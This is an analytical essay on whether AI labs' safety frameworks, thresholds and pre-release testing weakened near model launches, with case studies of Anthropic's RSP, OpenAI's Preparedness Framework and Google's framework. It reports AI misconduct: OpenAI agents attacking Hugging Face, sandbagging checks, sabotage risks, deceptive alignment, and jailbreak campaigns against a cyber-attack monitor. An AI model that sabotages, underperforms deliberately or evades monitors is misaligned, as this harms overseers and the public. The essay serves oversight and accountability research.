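The result also depends on the length of the window. Anyone who chooses it after looking at the dates will tend to pick a length that makes the pattern look strong, even if that length seems natural, as two weeks does. With a 30-day window, seven of the eleven revisions count as falling just before a release, but chance predicts five, so the pattern nearly disappears. The definition of a release also affects the count. xAI released a small coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, eight days after revising its framework. Counting that as a seventh hit in the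 two-week window would be fair only if every other small model also counted towards N, which would raise the number of hits that chance predicts.

### The coincidence of 24 February

RSP 3.0 took effect on the same day that Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, a model so capable that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. That timing looks far more damning than the 42-day gap between the policy taking effect and the model's announcement.

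But nobody would have chosen in advance to compare revision dates with the first day of a model's internal use. If Anthropic starts using eight major models a year internally, the chance that at least one of its eight RSP revisions would land on such a day by chance is about 16%. People could also have matched the revision to a system card, a funding round or the end of a training run, and each extra possibility makes a coincidence more likely.

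The rewrite also began before the first day of internal use, so that day can't have prompted it. The text of one goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which belongs to the new policy, is dated 19 February, and Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change a year earlier. Anthropic may well have expected a model of this kind, though, while it was preparing the new policy.

A framework's effective date is poor evidence of when the company decided to revise it. Under Anthropic's RSP, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect. Outsiders may therefore get no advance notice, and they can't tell from the date whether the board approved a change before or after staff saw the new model's test results.

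### Two innocent reasons for a cluster

Before a launch, staff apply the framework to a model more capable than any the company has tested. They are likely to discover then if a definition is ambiguous or a test no longer works. We would therefore expect revisions close to releases whether companies are repairing their frameworks or weakening them.

Anthropic published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in October 2024, a week before it released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The revision addressed problems Anthropic had found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and some of them left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. It had also replaced some of the tests named in the policy with ones it considered better, and the old wording didn't make clear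 whether that required a formal amendment.

The dates are evidence against pure chance, but they do little to separate erosion from repair. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose erosion would put 60% of revisions in the two weeks before a release and repair would put 50% there. Finding six of eleven revisions in that window would then be about equally likely under both explanations, with a likelihood ratio of (0.6/0.5)⁶ × (0.4/0.5)⁵, or 0.98.

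Suppose that 80% of pre-release revisions loosen a requirement the next model is about to trigger if the revisions reflect erosion, and 40% do if they reflect repair. Finding one such revision would then double the odds of erosion over repair, a larger shift than all eleven dates produced together.

The other innocent reason is a deadline unrelated to any product. The companies that agreed in Seoul to write frameworks had promised to publish them by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Meta published its first framework on 3 February. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates Google's revision to 4 February, and xAI published its draft the same month. Google's revision came one day before Gemini 2.0 Pro, but its timing probably had more to do with the summit than with the model. Without that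 revision, five of ten revisions fall in the window, and the probability of that many falling there by chance rises from 3% to about 9%.

On the same occasion, in an update on its commitments dated 7 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was working on a new version of its Preparedness Framework with refined risk thresholds, to be published later that year. The revision was thus under way more than two months before o3's release, which rules out a last-minute rewrite. But OpenAI had shown o3 to the public in December 2024, so it knew which model was coming, and it could choose when in the year to publish the framework.

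### Google has mostly added rules

Google has revised its framework three times, and each revision has mostly made it stricter. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists four areas of risk in the first version, from 17 May 2024: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Version 2.0 added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals.

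With version 3.0, Google added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Google already reviewed its safeguards before releasing a model that had reached a threshold. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) reports that the new version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, because such models can be dangerous before any customer has them. The revision also "sharpened" the definitions of the thresholds to pick out the most critical threats. This may have narrowed some thresholds, so the table lists this version as only mostly tightened.

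Version 3.1 introduced tracked capability levels, set below the main thresholds and meant to catch significant but less than severe harm. It also raised the recommended security for models that people could misuse. The new standard includes background checks, teams that look for insider threats and exercises simulating well-resourced attackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at GovAI, calls the update a meaningful improvement but finds several parts vague. For instance, Google doesn't explain how a "significant" biological or chemical harm differs from a "severe" one.

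The same author noticed that this was the only version Google had published without a press release. Google instead added a short note to the September announcement. If it had revised the framework mainly for appearances, it would probably have drawn more attention to the strictest version.

Google's record counts against the strongest form of the competitive argument, because Google faced the same rivals as Anthropic and still made its rules stricter. But the stricter rules might never delay a release, because version 3.1 allows exceptions. Google can accept a model whose security falls short of the recommended level if it judges the existing protection adequate, for example because that protection matches what others apply to similar models. It can also consider whether rivals' public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. Google may also have had more room to add rules, since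 it had initially promised less than Anthropic in its framework.

### Meta, xAI and the revisions that came late

Meta's history is too short to show whether it tends to change its rules before launches. It published its first framework in February 2025 and replaced it fourteen months later. That replacement is only one case, and it isn't an ordinary revision.

xAI finalized its framework later than it had promised. Its February 2025 draft promised a final version within three months, but the company took about six. The main problem is that xAI released Grok 4, its flagship model, on 9 July, while the policy was still a draft. The delay looks harmless in a table of revision dates because the final version appears there 30 days before Grok 4 Fast, a later and less important model.

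A developer under pressure before a launch can put off writing rules or interpret existing ones generously, and neither will show up as a revision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions for updates in all twelve policies it covered, but rules on how often to run evaluations in only nine. Revising a framework is normal and permitted, so the absence of a revision is sometimes as informative as a revision.

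### Direction and stated reasons

The table offers little evidence that the revisions closest to releases loosened rules the most, as we would expect if developers were loosening them to get models out. Of the six revisions made within two weeks before a release, RSP 2.2 clearly loosened a requirement and Google's version 2.0 mostly tightened its framework. The other four were mixed, mostly clarifications or hard to classify. The largest loosening, RSP 3.0, came six weeks before Anthropic's next major release. Six cases are too few to rule out a connection between a revision's timing and its direction.

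RSP 2.2 is still the best single case for erosion. It eased the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release of the first model for which Anthropic activated ASL-3, by removing some insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question didn't depend much on such insiders, which could be true regardless of the timing.

OpenAI's version 2 is harder to classify. Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that OpenAI had stopped tracking models' ability to persuade people but had begun studying whether models could hide their capabilities or resist being shut down. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) thought it a clear improvement that OpenAI now considered the risk of its own models misbehaving inside the company. He also noted that the old version had put more emphasis on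 forecasting capabilities, so that safeguards could be ready in time, and that the new one had no safety buffer. Mowshowitz objected to dropping persuasion, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that such a document exists to track risks long before they become problems.

Dropping forecasting is the change that matters most for lead times, but o3's release the next day is little evidence of why OpenAI made it. A forecast would help with later models, so dropping it wouldn't get o3 released any sooner.

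A stated reason is more useful when outsiders can check it. RSP 2.0 lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It had missed the old deadline by three days, so a much shorter extension would have been enough to avoid another such breach. Alaska Airlines also had a reasonable explanation each time it lengthened the interval between greasings, but Anthropic promised more thorough testing in return, and later system cards could show whether that happened.

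By contrast, Anthropic publicly explained the new weapons threshold in RSP 3.3 by saying it would "better track the threat model of concern", a reason that could justify almost any change. Anthropic gave the change its own section in the August 2026 *Risk Report*, along with the other RSP changes since the previous report. This is a good habit because readers can see several changes together, something NASA's reviewers rarely did.

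The threshold for automating AI research has changed even more often. Anthropic introduced it in RSP 2.0, split it in two in 2.1, redefined it in 3.0 and adjusted the definition again in 3.1 and 3.4. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to define, which fits the repair view. On the drift view, a series of changes to one rule is more suspicious than a single change if most of them move in the same direction.

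### OpenAI kept the old threshold for Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had a good opportunity to revise its framework just before a release. On 7 August, it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its thresholds, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A new definition of Critical at that point could have kept Astra from being classified as Critical.

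OpenAI instead applied the existing threshold and designated the model Critical on 1 September. By then it had imposed stricter monitoring, and it said the new approach "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. The rewrite still wasn't among the nine announcements posted on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November. In May, the company had published a separate framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for handling its most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

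This is better evidence against erosion than any of the gaps in the table, because OpenAI kept a rule when changing it would have been most convenient. But it is only one case, and the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, and the company would have struggled to defend raising its danger threshold weeks later.

Delaying the rewrite also has a drawback. OpenAI now uses safeguards that its main public framework doesn't describe, so outsiders can't easily tell if the company later relaxes them.

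On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If Anthropic revises the RSP before releases resume, the revision will almost certainly fall close to a launch again, so the test will be whether the new version relaxes a requirement that the delayed models haven't met.

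## Were thresholds and standards moved for safety reasons?

The wording of a revision is better evidence of its purpose than its date. When a developer replaces one rule with another, outsiders can compare the two and see what the new one allows. Three questions help to separate repair from erosion:

- Had new evidence arrived since the developer wrote the old rule?
- Would the next model have failed the old text?
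- Did actual protection weaken?

A change to a safety rule is probably a repair if the developer had learned that the old rule was wrong and protection stayed about as strong. It is more likely erosion if the developer had learned nothing new, its next model was about to fail the old rule, and protection weakened. A developer whose model would have failed may still have changed the rule in good faith, because a rule that blocks a harmless model needs correcting. But that developer also had a motive to weaken the rule, so the evidence for the change should be stronger.

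| Change | New evidence? | Would the next model have failed? | Weaker protection? | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its sixfold buffer and three-month testing, October 2024 | Yes, about the tests | Probably, on procedure | Slightly | Repair |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security, May 2025 | None published | Unknown | Yes, on paper | Erosion |
| Anthropic replaces its AI research threshold, February 2026 | Yes, models were close to it | Possibly | Less warning | Undecided |
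| Anthropic rewords its novel weapons threshold, May 2026 | None published | Unknown | No sign of it | Undecided |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, April 2025 | None published | Unknown | Yes, before release | Erosion, but a weaker case |

### The sixfold buffer and the three-month interval

Anthropic measured the buffer in its first RSP in effective compute, which combines the computing power spent on training a model with the gains from better methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a model as having six times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with six times the training compute. The buffer required tests to flag models at no more than one-sixth of the effective compute at which they would become dangerous. For example, if models became dangerous at 600 (in arbitrary units), the tests had to flag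 a model at 100.

Anthropic's own estimate of the pace of progress makes it possible to convert the buffer into months. It reckoned that between 2018 and 2024 effective compute grew about 4.2-fold a year through extra computing power, 2.8-fold through more efficient algorithms and 3-fold through improvements after the main training run. Together that is 4.2 × 2.8 × 3, or about 35-fold a year. Sixfold growth then takes

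ln 6 / ln 35 ≈ 0.5 years.

The buffer therefore covered about six months of average progress. Progress could use up about half of it between tests three months apart, and nearly all of it between tests six months apart.

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure after failing to design one area's tests around it. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. A fourfold rise in effective compute still triggers a full round, even within the six months. But the six-month limit now applies to when a round starts, and Anthropic aims to finish each round within about a month, so results can be about seven months apart.

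SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, objected that Anthropic was replacing precise commitments with vague ones. Under the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a model reached the autonomy threshold when it succeeded at half of a set of tasks. The new version had no such score, and SaferAI warned that Anthropic could move the threshold as its models improved. In the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, another critic pointed out that the chief executive would judge the evidence while having a huge incentive to release the model. A defender replied that the old policy hadn't fully specified any test either. Anthropic had described the tasks in the first RSP as placeholders that would almost certainly change.

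This change still looks mostly like a repair. Anthropic had a year's evidence that it could not measure the buffer it had promised. The next model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would probably have violated the old text's procedural requirements, because nobody had yet built tests that could establish the buffer. There is little reason to think the model was dangerous. A member of Anthropic's stress-testing team conceded that the latest tests had significantly understated the models' capabilities, but said the models were too far from the thresholds for this to matter.

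The case for the longer interval is weaker, because models were improving fast enough to use up the entire old buffer in that time.

### ASL-3 activation and the excluded insiders

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company called the step precautionary and provisional because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID with the model's help. Anthropic added the protections before it had proof of the danger, as a safety margin is meant to allow.

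Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had relaxed the security half of the standard. The old text required protection against Anthropic's employees, apart from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text also exempts "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defines as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still requires protection against other employees, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who aren't targeting Anthropic in particular.

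Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 security addresses. For weapons, it thought the main danger was that many people would get an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. In its view, the few employees who could steal the weights didn't change the risk much. For AI research, the danger was that a model might sabotage Anthropic's work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

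Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accused Anthropic of quietly lowering the standard at the last minute so that the company could meet it. He noted that outsiders don't know how many employees have the kind of access that now exempts them. If the exemption covers everyone who works with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it could apply to a large share of the technical staff. That would also weaken protection against outside attackers, because criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account.

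He also disputed Anthropic's two reasons. He argued that someone might steal a valuable model for commercial purposes, after which it could spread to people who wanted a weapon. A stolen model that could do a junior AI researcher's work would also help a less careful developer catch up. His best point is that ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every later model up to the next threshold, which was very high. Anthropic's reasons fit Claude Opus 4 fairly well, but a model just short of that threshold much less well.

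Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had already been breaking its own rule. The RSP required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic reached that point with Opus 4 before 14 May, it had to meet the old standard until then, and if it did, it is unclear why it needed a lower one. If it reached that point later, it did so within about a week of the launch, which would be worrying for other reasons.

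Greenblatt allowed for innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. The RSP permitted such measures and gave the example of storing the weights on an isolated network. But the published explanation for the change discusses only the threats, not whether Anthropic had complied. When Obsolete asked about a different lapsed promise, a spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update its policy "at any time" and pointed to the approval process. That answer doesn't settle whether Opus 4's security would have met the old standard.

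In RSP 2.1, Anthropic dropped the promise that Obsolete had asked about, which was to design the next level's tests by the time it reached the current level. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it had described the capabilities that would require ASL-4, the next set of safeguards, but not the tests. It had also postponed the details of ASL-4 for advanced weapons to a later update. Staff can't start building safeguards on time if the requirements are undecided.

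The insider change is the strongest case for erosion among the five. Anthropic published no new evidence, and it could have made the same arguments when it wrote the old text in October 2024. Karnofsky later recalled disagreements among staff about whether ASL-3 had to stop a sophisticated insider. Those disagreements could mean that the old text was unclear, or that Anthropic was struggling to meet it. The company lowered the requirement just before having to apply it. The immediate harm was probably small, though, and Greenblatt himself didn't think that slightly weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal.

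A larger gap in ASL-3 was in its implementation rather than its wording. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had not covered 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap came to light because Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, in which it has to describe how its safeguards work in practice. Comparing versions of the RSP could not have revealed it.

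### The threshold for automating AI research

Under RSP 2.2, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic then needed ASL-3 security and an affirmative case, a document that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. The higher AI R&D-5 threshold, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress, required security against attacks by states.

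Anthropic also had to treat a model as past a threshold if it couldn't show otherwise, and this made the AI R&D-4 threshold awkward by early 2026. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it knew when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that future models "would be close". On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 still fell short but admitted that this was getting harder to establish, and it removed the threshold two weeks later.

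Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has only one threshold for AI research, a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This is nearly the old definition of AI R&D-5, which Anthropic had translated into roughly 1,000-fold (35²) growth in effective compute in a year. Anthropic therefore kept the upper threshold and deleted the lower one. Its general explanation was that it could not yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

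Anthropic introduced this threshold in the October 2024 revision and dropped it sixteen months later, as its models approached it, which makes SaferAI's warning about moving goalposts look prescient. The dropped threshold would have given an earlier warning than the upper one, which Anthropic kept. Greenblatt had complained in 2025 that the upper threshold was much too high. He thought AI might be making research about five times faster before Anthropic had to protect its models against states, and that the measurements might lag behind events.

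But the deletion saved Anthropic little work. It already had ASL-3 security, and on 10 February it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much the same material as an affirmative case. RSP 3.0 also has a threshold for sabotage. It applies to models that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly undermine the company's work, even if they can't replace a junior researcher. Anthropic may therefore have to analyse this risk earlier than under the old rule.

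The main loss was a signal to prepare for the next threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in RSP 3.0 that adding earlier thresholds that were easier to measure might be sensible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) contains the same sentence, but Anthropic had still not added any such thresholds.

By then, Anthropic had adjusted the remaining threshold twice. In April, it specified that progress itself had to double, not just researchers' productivity. For example, if effective compute would normally grow 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. In July, Anthropic excluded cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools double it back to normal, the threshold is not met. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a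 steady pace may simply continue. This change is reasonable, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross.

These details matter because Anthropic was very close to the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the company's accounts of automated research in its February and August Risk Reports. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic wrote in August that the signs pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the unredacted text, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. It thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the latest revision, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

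On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had now met the threshold. Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet it, so Anthropic based the claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. If Anthropic had raised the threshold to avoid ever crossing it, the company would probably not have announced less than nine months later that it had done so, based partly on a forecast. The announcement also fits Karnofsky's prediction that staff would reach uncomfortable conclusions more readily once the penalty was removed.

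However, the declaration committed Anthropic to much less than it would have under the old rules. Crossing AI R&D-5 would have obliged the company to protect its models against theft by states. Under RSP 3.4, the company only recommends such protection. Anthropic also hasn't published the forecasts behind the declaration, so outsiders can't check them.

The public evidence isn't enough to decide whether Anthropic replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold because it was badly designed or because Anthropic's models were about to cross it. Both were probably true. The best test would have been to determine whether the next model, Mythos Preview, crossed the threshold as originally written, but RSP 3.0 no longer called for that determination.

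### When help with new weapons counts as dangerous

In RSP 3.0, a model reached the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. The weapon had to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since RSP 3.3, in May 2026, the model has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts without whom such projects usually fail. It must enable a well-resourced team to do the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it, without the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise need. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes.

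Replacing an expert is harder than helping one, so this change raised the threshold. But another change lowered it, because the weapon now only has to be about as harmful as COVID-19.

| What the model can do | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help experts make a weapon far worse than COVID-19, without replacing a specialist | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Replace a specialist for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19, but not help with a worse one | Not crossed | Crossed |

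Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which it released two days after RSP 3.3. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes Anthropic's claim that its arguments for placing earlier models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. ConductAtlas objects that Anthropic made this judgement alone, and that outside reviewers or regulators might disagree. The claim is sound for a model that gives experts little help of any kind, but it is less useful for a future model like the one in the table's first row, which would have triggered the old threshold but not the new one.

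Some evidence supports calling the change a clarification. RSP 2.2 had described a similar threshold as enabling people with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to approximate a world-class state weapons team. The new text is closer to that than to RSP 3.0, so the February wording may have been the exception.

Protection doesn't seem to have weakened either. Anthropic's planned safeguards for this threshold are the same in both versions. According to gentic.news, the company judged that its next major model, Mythos 5, did not reach the new threshold but added protections against novel weapons anyway.

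Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, which makes that work harder for those protections to stop. Ordinary research can also involve toxins; the drug captopril, for example, came from the study of toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic built the jailbreak-finding method it completed in October 2026 partly with sophisticated attackers in mind.

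The larger weakness is in how Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A group of outside researchers reviewed the public evidence for a later model, Mythos 5.1, and agreed that it probably had not. But they found that the decision relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three had assessed how much the model would help with chemical weapons, so one person changing their mind could reverse a majority view.

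The reviewers also thought that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, might have underestimated the model. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens, the units of text by which companies price its output. The reviewers estimated that those tokens cost about $50, that a comparable researcher is paid $150 to $250 an hour, and that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. A larger token limit would have cost little to try and might have improved the model's score.

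Anthropic let outsiders examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for other dangers, but disclosed no such check for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers found this highly concerning, and said they knew of no new automated test for the threshold since the end of May. Outside checks are possible, since the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had reviewed confidential evidence for an earlier Risk Report.

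Anthropic published no new evidence for rewording the threshold, and it is unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old version. The company could largely settle the matter by testing the model against both versions and publishing the results. This case is still undecided, but unlike the insider change, the rewording did not visibly reduce protection.

### OpenAI and persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI assessed its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, for instance to influence an election. It had promised not to release any model it rated above medium risk. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI then dropped this assessment. OpenAI said it would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service, and monitor how people used its models after release.

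The new Preparedness Framework tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what already existed, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these criteria badly because propaganda tends to work gradually, and its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else people read. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the decision seemed reasonable, because persuasion is difficult to test before release and much vaguer than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasive ability can also be useful. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories.

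Critics thought the timing was poor. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on it. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings, argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states.

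OpenAI did not justify the change with evidence that persuasion had become less dangerous. It released o3 the next day, just after it stopped making the assessment that could have shown whether the model would fail. There is no particular reason to think o3 would have failed, and the revision had been under way for at least two months. Still, the protection before release was weaker, and nothing equivalent replaced the assessment.

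Google did the opposite five months later, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's old test was any good, since a threshold is easier to define than to test for, but it weakens the argument that the risk was too vague for a safety framework. On balance, OpenAI's change looks more like a weakening of its standards than a correction. The case is less clear than Anthropic's exclusion of insiders, because a test that measured persuasion badly may have protected few people.

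Monitoring also starts too late to replace a test. OpenAI can close the account of a propaganda campaign that uses its models, but only after noticing the campaign, and by then some voters will have seen the material.

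## Are models declared ready on less testing?

A developer can lose its margin without changing its thresholds or standards if it tests a model less before declaring it ready. In the best-known accusation of this kind, the Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com.

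GPT-4 went through six months of tests before its 2023 release. Two years later, some testers had less than a week with a new model. One of them, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called this "reckless" and thought OpenAI should have been getting more cautious. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* mentions two further complaints. OpenAI had promised to give models extra training on dangerous material to see how much they could help a determined attacker, but had done this only with older, weaker models. Testers also sometimes received a checkpoint, a snapshot of a model still in development, instead of the version later released to the public.

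OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days later, OpenAI published a new Preparedness Framework built on automated testing. Every model it covers goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with warning levels set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group can also request "deep dives", which are slower studies such as laboratory trials and work by outside experts. If a model stays below the warning levels, the group may conclude that it has not reached High capability and recommend nothing more.

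The contrast between six months and a few days probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but it didn't publish how long any of them had access to the model. The six months seem to cover the whole testing campaign, while the few days are how long particular testers had.

### Days of access since 2024

miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* has the fullest public list of testing times. An AI model compiled the list from system cards and evaluators' reports, and miclchen spot-checked the results. The table shows the main entries for three evaluators: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people; and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body.

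| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Sept 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
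| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |

METR already had less than a week to test o1-preview seven months before the Financial Times article. Its time with OpenAI's models then grew to three weeks for GPT-5, before falling to two. The trend the newspaper described therefore didn't continue at OpenAI, at least for METR, but UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models started short and had become shorter by February 2026. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, however, and many releases are missing because nobody published how long testers had.

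The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and all of these periods look short by comparison. The period for GPT-5 came closest, as METR received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release, and spent three weeks on the work.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a launch schedule that left too little time for a test. Apollo received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. OpenAI published the system card for a rival model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on the day of Anthropic's launch. The timing is consistent with competition reducing the time for testing, but one shared date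 is weak evidence of that.

Figures are scarcer after April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from 3 September, lists evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that UK AISI would get no access to the two companies' next models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. If those reports were right, UK AISI's testing time for these models had fallen to zero.

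### What a longer test adds

Suppose, for illustration, that testers need ten days on average to find a certain dangerous flaw, and are equally likely to find it at any moment. Their chance of finding it within t days is 1 − exp(−t/10), which is 26% for three days and 78% for fifteen. If automation makes the testers five times as fast, they have the same 78% chance in three days. OpenAI's defence of automated testing is sound for flaws of this kind, but not for dangers that automated tests can't measure at any speed, such as whether a novice can carry out the model's instructions in a real laboratory.

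Staff also need time to read the results. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which a group of state attorneys general sent in August, quotes a report based on accounts from four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices. The four said the company often ran several evaluations at once, so fast and with so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. If so, automation has shifted part of the delay from running the tests to understanding the results, and a deadline can also cut short the time for that.

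Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list three things an outside evaluator needs: access to the model, which can range from exchanging messages with it to inspecting its internal calculations; information about how the developer trained and tested it; and time. More time lets evaluators design tests for a particular model, fix faulty ones and repeat surprising results, so it can prevent both false alarms and missed dangers. It also occupies the developer's staff and can interfere with the release schedule.

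Testers' skill can matter more than the hours they spend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a campaign in which testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on many different requests, against a monitor that blocks help with cyberattacks. They found six complete ones, or about one per 229 hours. UK AISI found one in about ten hours, and that jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of prohibited requests when given 200 tries at each. The two efforts aren't strictly comparable, because the longer campaign used earlier models, but OpenAI also noticed that more skilled groups tended to succeed sooner.

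OpenAI judged that the six jailbreaks were no reason to block the launch, since the monitor was only one of several defences. It released the model and said it would fix them. This may have been reasonable, but a longer search would not have protected anyone if the company would have treated further jailbreaks the same way.

Better information can also make a test more convincing without making it longer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) gives two examples from METR's work on GPT-5. An automated review of the model's reasoning helped rule out deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

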